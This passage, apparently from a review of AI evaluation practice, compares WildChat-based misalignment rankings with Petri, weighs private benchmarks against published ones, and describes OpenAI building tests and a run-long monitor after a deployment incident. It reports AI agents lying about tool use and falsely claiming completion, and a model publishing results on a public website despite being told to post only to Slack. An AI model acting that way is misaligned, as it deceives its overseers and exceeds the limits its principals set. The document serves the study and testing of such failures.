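WildChat works much less well for agents. In the six categories most closely tied to agents' work, including lying about tools and false claims of completion, errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. A few very large misses probably account for much of that figure, since the same post gives an average error of only 3.6 across the eight misalignment categories, which include these six. WildChat is weaker here because most of the sampled conversations were short. About 67% had two user messages or fewer, and 3% contained only a greeting. A shop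 would learn little from them about how its agent handles a failed refund.

Sheahan and Carroll then compared WildChat with Petri, which tests for severe misbehavior in invented situations. They collected replies from 15 models by four companies to 10,000 WildChat prompts, and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. For the 11 models with published Petri scores, the two rankings ordered 53 of the 55 pairs the same way, with a rank correlation of 0.973.

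Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for this match and don't know which is correct:

- A model's behavior in everyday chats may reflect a general tendency that also determines how it acts when the stakes are high. If so, cheap tests on ordinary conversations could give early warning of serious problems.
- Petri's overall score may depend largely on ordinary faults, such as invented facts or poor judgment about when to refuse. If so, both methods measure general quality, and the match says little about severe failures.

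Ranking the models on Petri's most serious failures alone could tell these explanations apart. If WildChat still predicted the order, the first explanation would be more convincing. Until someone does this, a good WildChat ranking shouldn't replace tests for severe harm.

The judge could also have favored models from its own company. Sheahan and Carroll repeated the ranking with another judge, o3, and the order barely changed. But o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this doesn't rule out the possibility that both judges favor OpenAI models.

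### Benchmarks that outsiders cannot inspect

When a company builds a benchmark from its own traffic, customers and competitors usually cannot check the results. *How we compare model quality in Cursor* (Jain, 2026) argues for keeping such a benchmark private. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, traces finished code back to the request that produced it and uses the pair as a task. Many tasks come from the company's internal code, so models are less likely to have seen the answers in training. Cursor updates the suite every few months as developers' habits change.

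OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a public coding benchmark, after finding that leading models could reproduce some of its solutions from memory. Jain also reports that Cursor's private rankings match developers' experience better than public benchmarks do. As a further check, Cursor runs controlled experiments on live traffic, which catch cases where an agent's output passes the grader but doesn't work well for developers.

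*Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) raises the main objection, that outsiders can't check whether a closed benchmark favors the vendor's own agent, or whether its mix of tasks suits anyone but that vendor's users. This bias can be unintentional. For example, if Cursor's engineers keep the requests that its own agent completed, the suite will lean toward work that this agent does well. Jain describes the sessions as coming from Cursor's engineering team, whose work may also differ from its customers'.

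Tencent instead writes new tasks in the proportions seen in its internal usage data and publishes them in full, including the tests and solutions. Anyone can rerun a task and look for unfair grading. But future models may train on the published answers, so Tencent plans to release new versions. Outsiders can't check that the proportions are right, because the usage data remain internal. Tencent also makes one of the two agent programs used in the evaluation, so it has an interest in the results.

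Neither approach solves the whole problem. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that companies collect conversations from users who agree to publication, then check privately how well those conversations predict real behavior. Outsiders could then run the tests, but they would still depend on the company for the check. Secrecy is less of a problem for the shop, because it is choosing an agent for its own customers and can keep its suite private. But if it advertises a 98% pass rate, it should let someone outside the company look at the tests.

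### Turning an incident into an evaluation

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) shows how real deployments and synthetic test suites can work together. OpenAI had given some of its staff access to a model that could work alone for long periods. It had run its usual tests on the model, but in use the model did things those tests had not captured. In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat service, but the model followed the benchmark's instructions to publish them on a public website.

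OpenAI paused access and wrote new adversarial tests based on what it had observed. It also trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, and added a monitor that follows a whole run and can stop it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, reported no serious evasion of the safeguards.

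This is a good argument for a small, closely watched launch, because the existing tests had missed the failures and limited access let OpenAI find them before most users could be affected. OpenAI also says that better results on the incident-based tests led to safer behavior in use, but it gives no figures. It changed the training and monitoring at the same time, so the tests' own contribution is unclear.

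OpenAI notes that a replay doesn't always reproduce the original misbehavior, partly because the copy of the environment is imperfect. So the shop should run the old agent several times first, as with the toaster test.

Suppose the shop's agent gives someone's address to a stranger. The shop could pause that function, build a test from the run, and write 20 variations with different excuses and order details. Once the agent passes, the shop could let it handle 1% of chats (500 a week) with staff watching. If the agent still made a serious mistake in one chat in 1,000, staff would have only a 39% chance of seeing it in a week, so the shop would still need the written variations.

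### Choosing tests for each decision

The shop can choose its tests according to the decision it faces:

| Decision | Start with | Add | What these tests can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to launch a first agent | Written scenarios, with staff playing some of the customers | A small launch that staff watch closely | Requests that nobody imagined |
| Whether to release a new version | Replays of recent conversations with the new agent | The regression suite, then a random sample after release to check the forecast | Very rare failures, and requests that new features attract |
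| Whether the agent could do rare, severe harm | Written scenarios that target the harm | Continuations of real runs, and tests based on past incidents | How often the harm occurs in real use |
| Whether an update broke something | Promoted failures and their paired cases | Hidden versions of the same cases | New kinds of failure |
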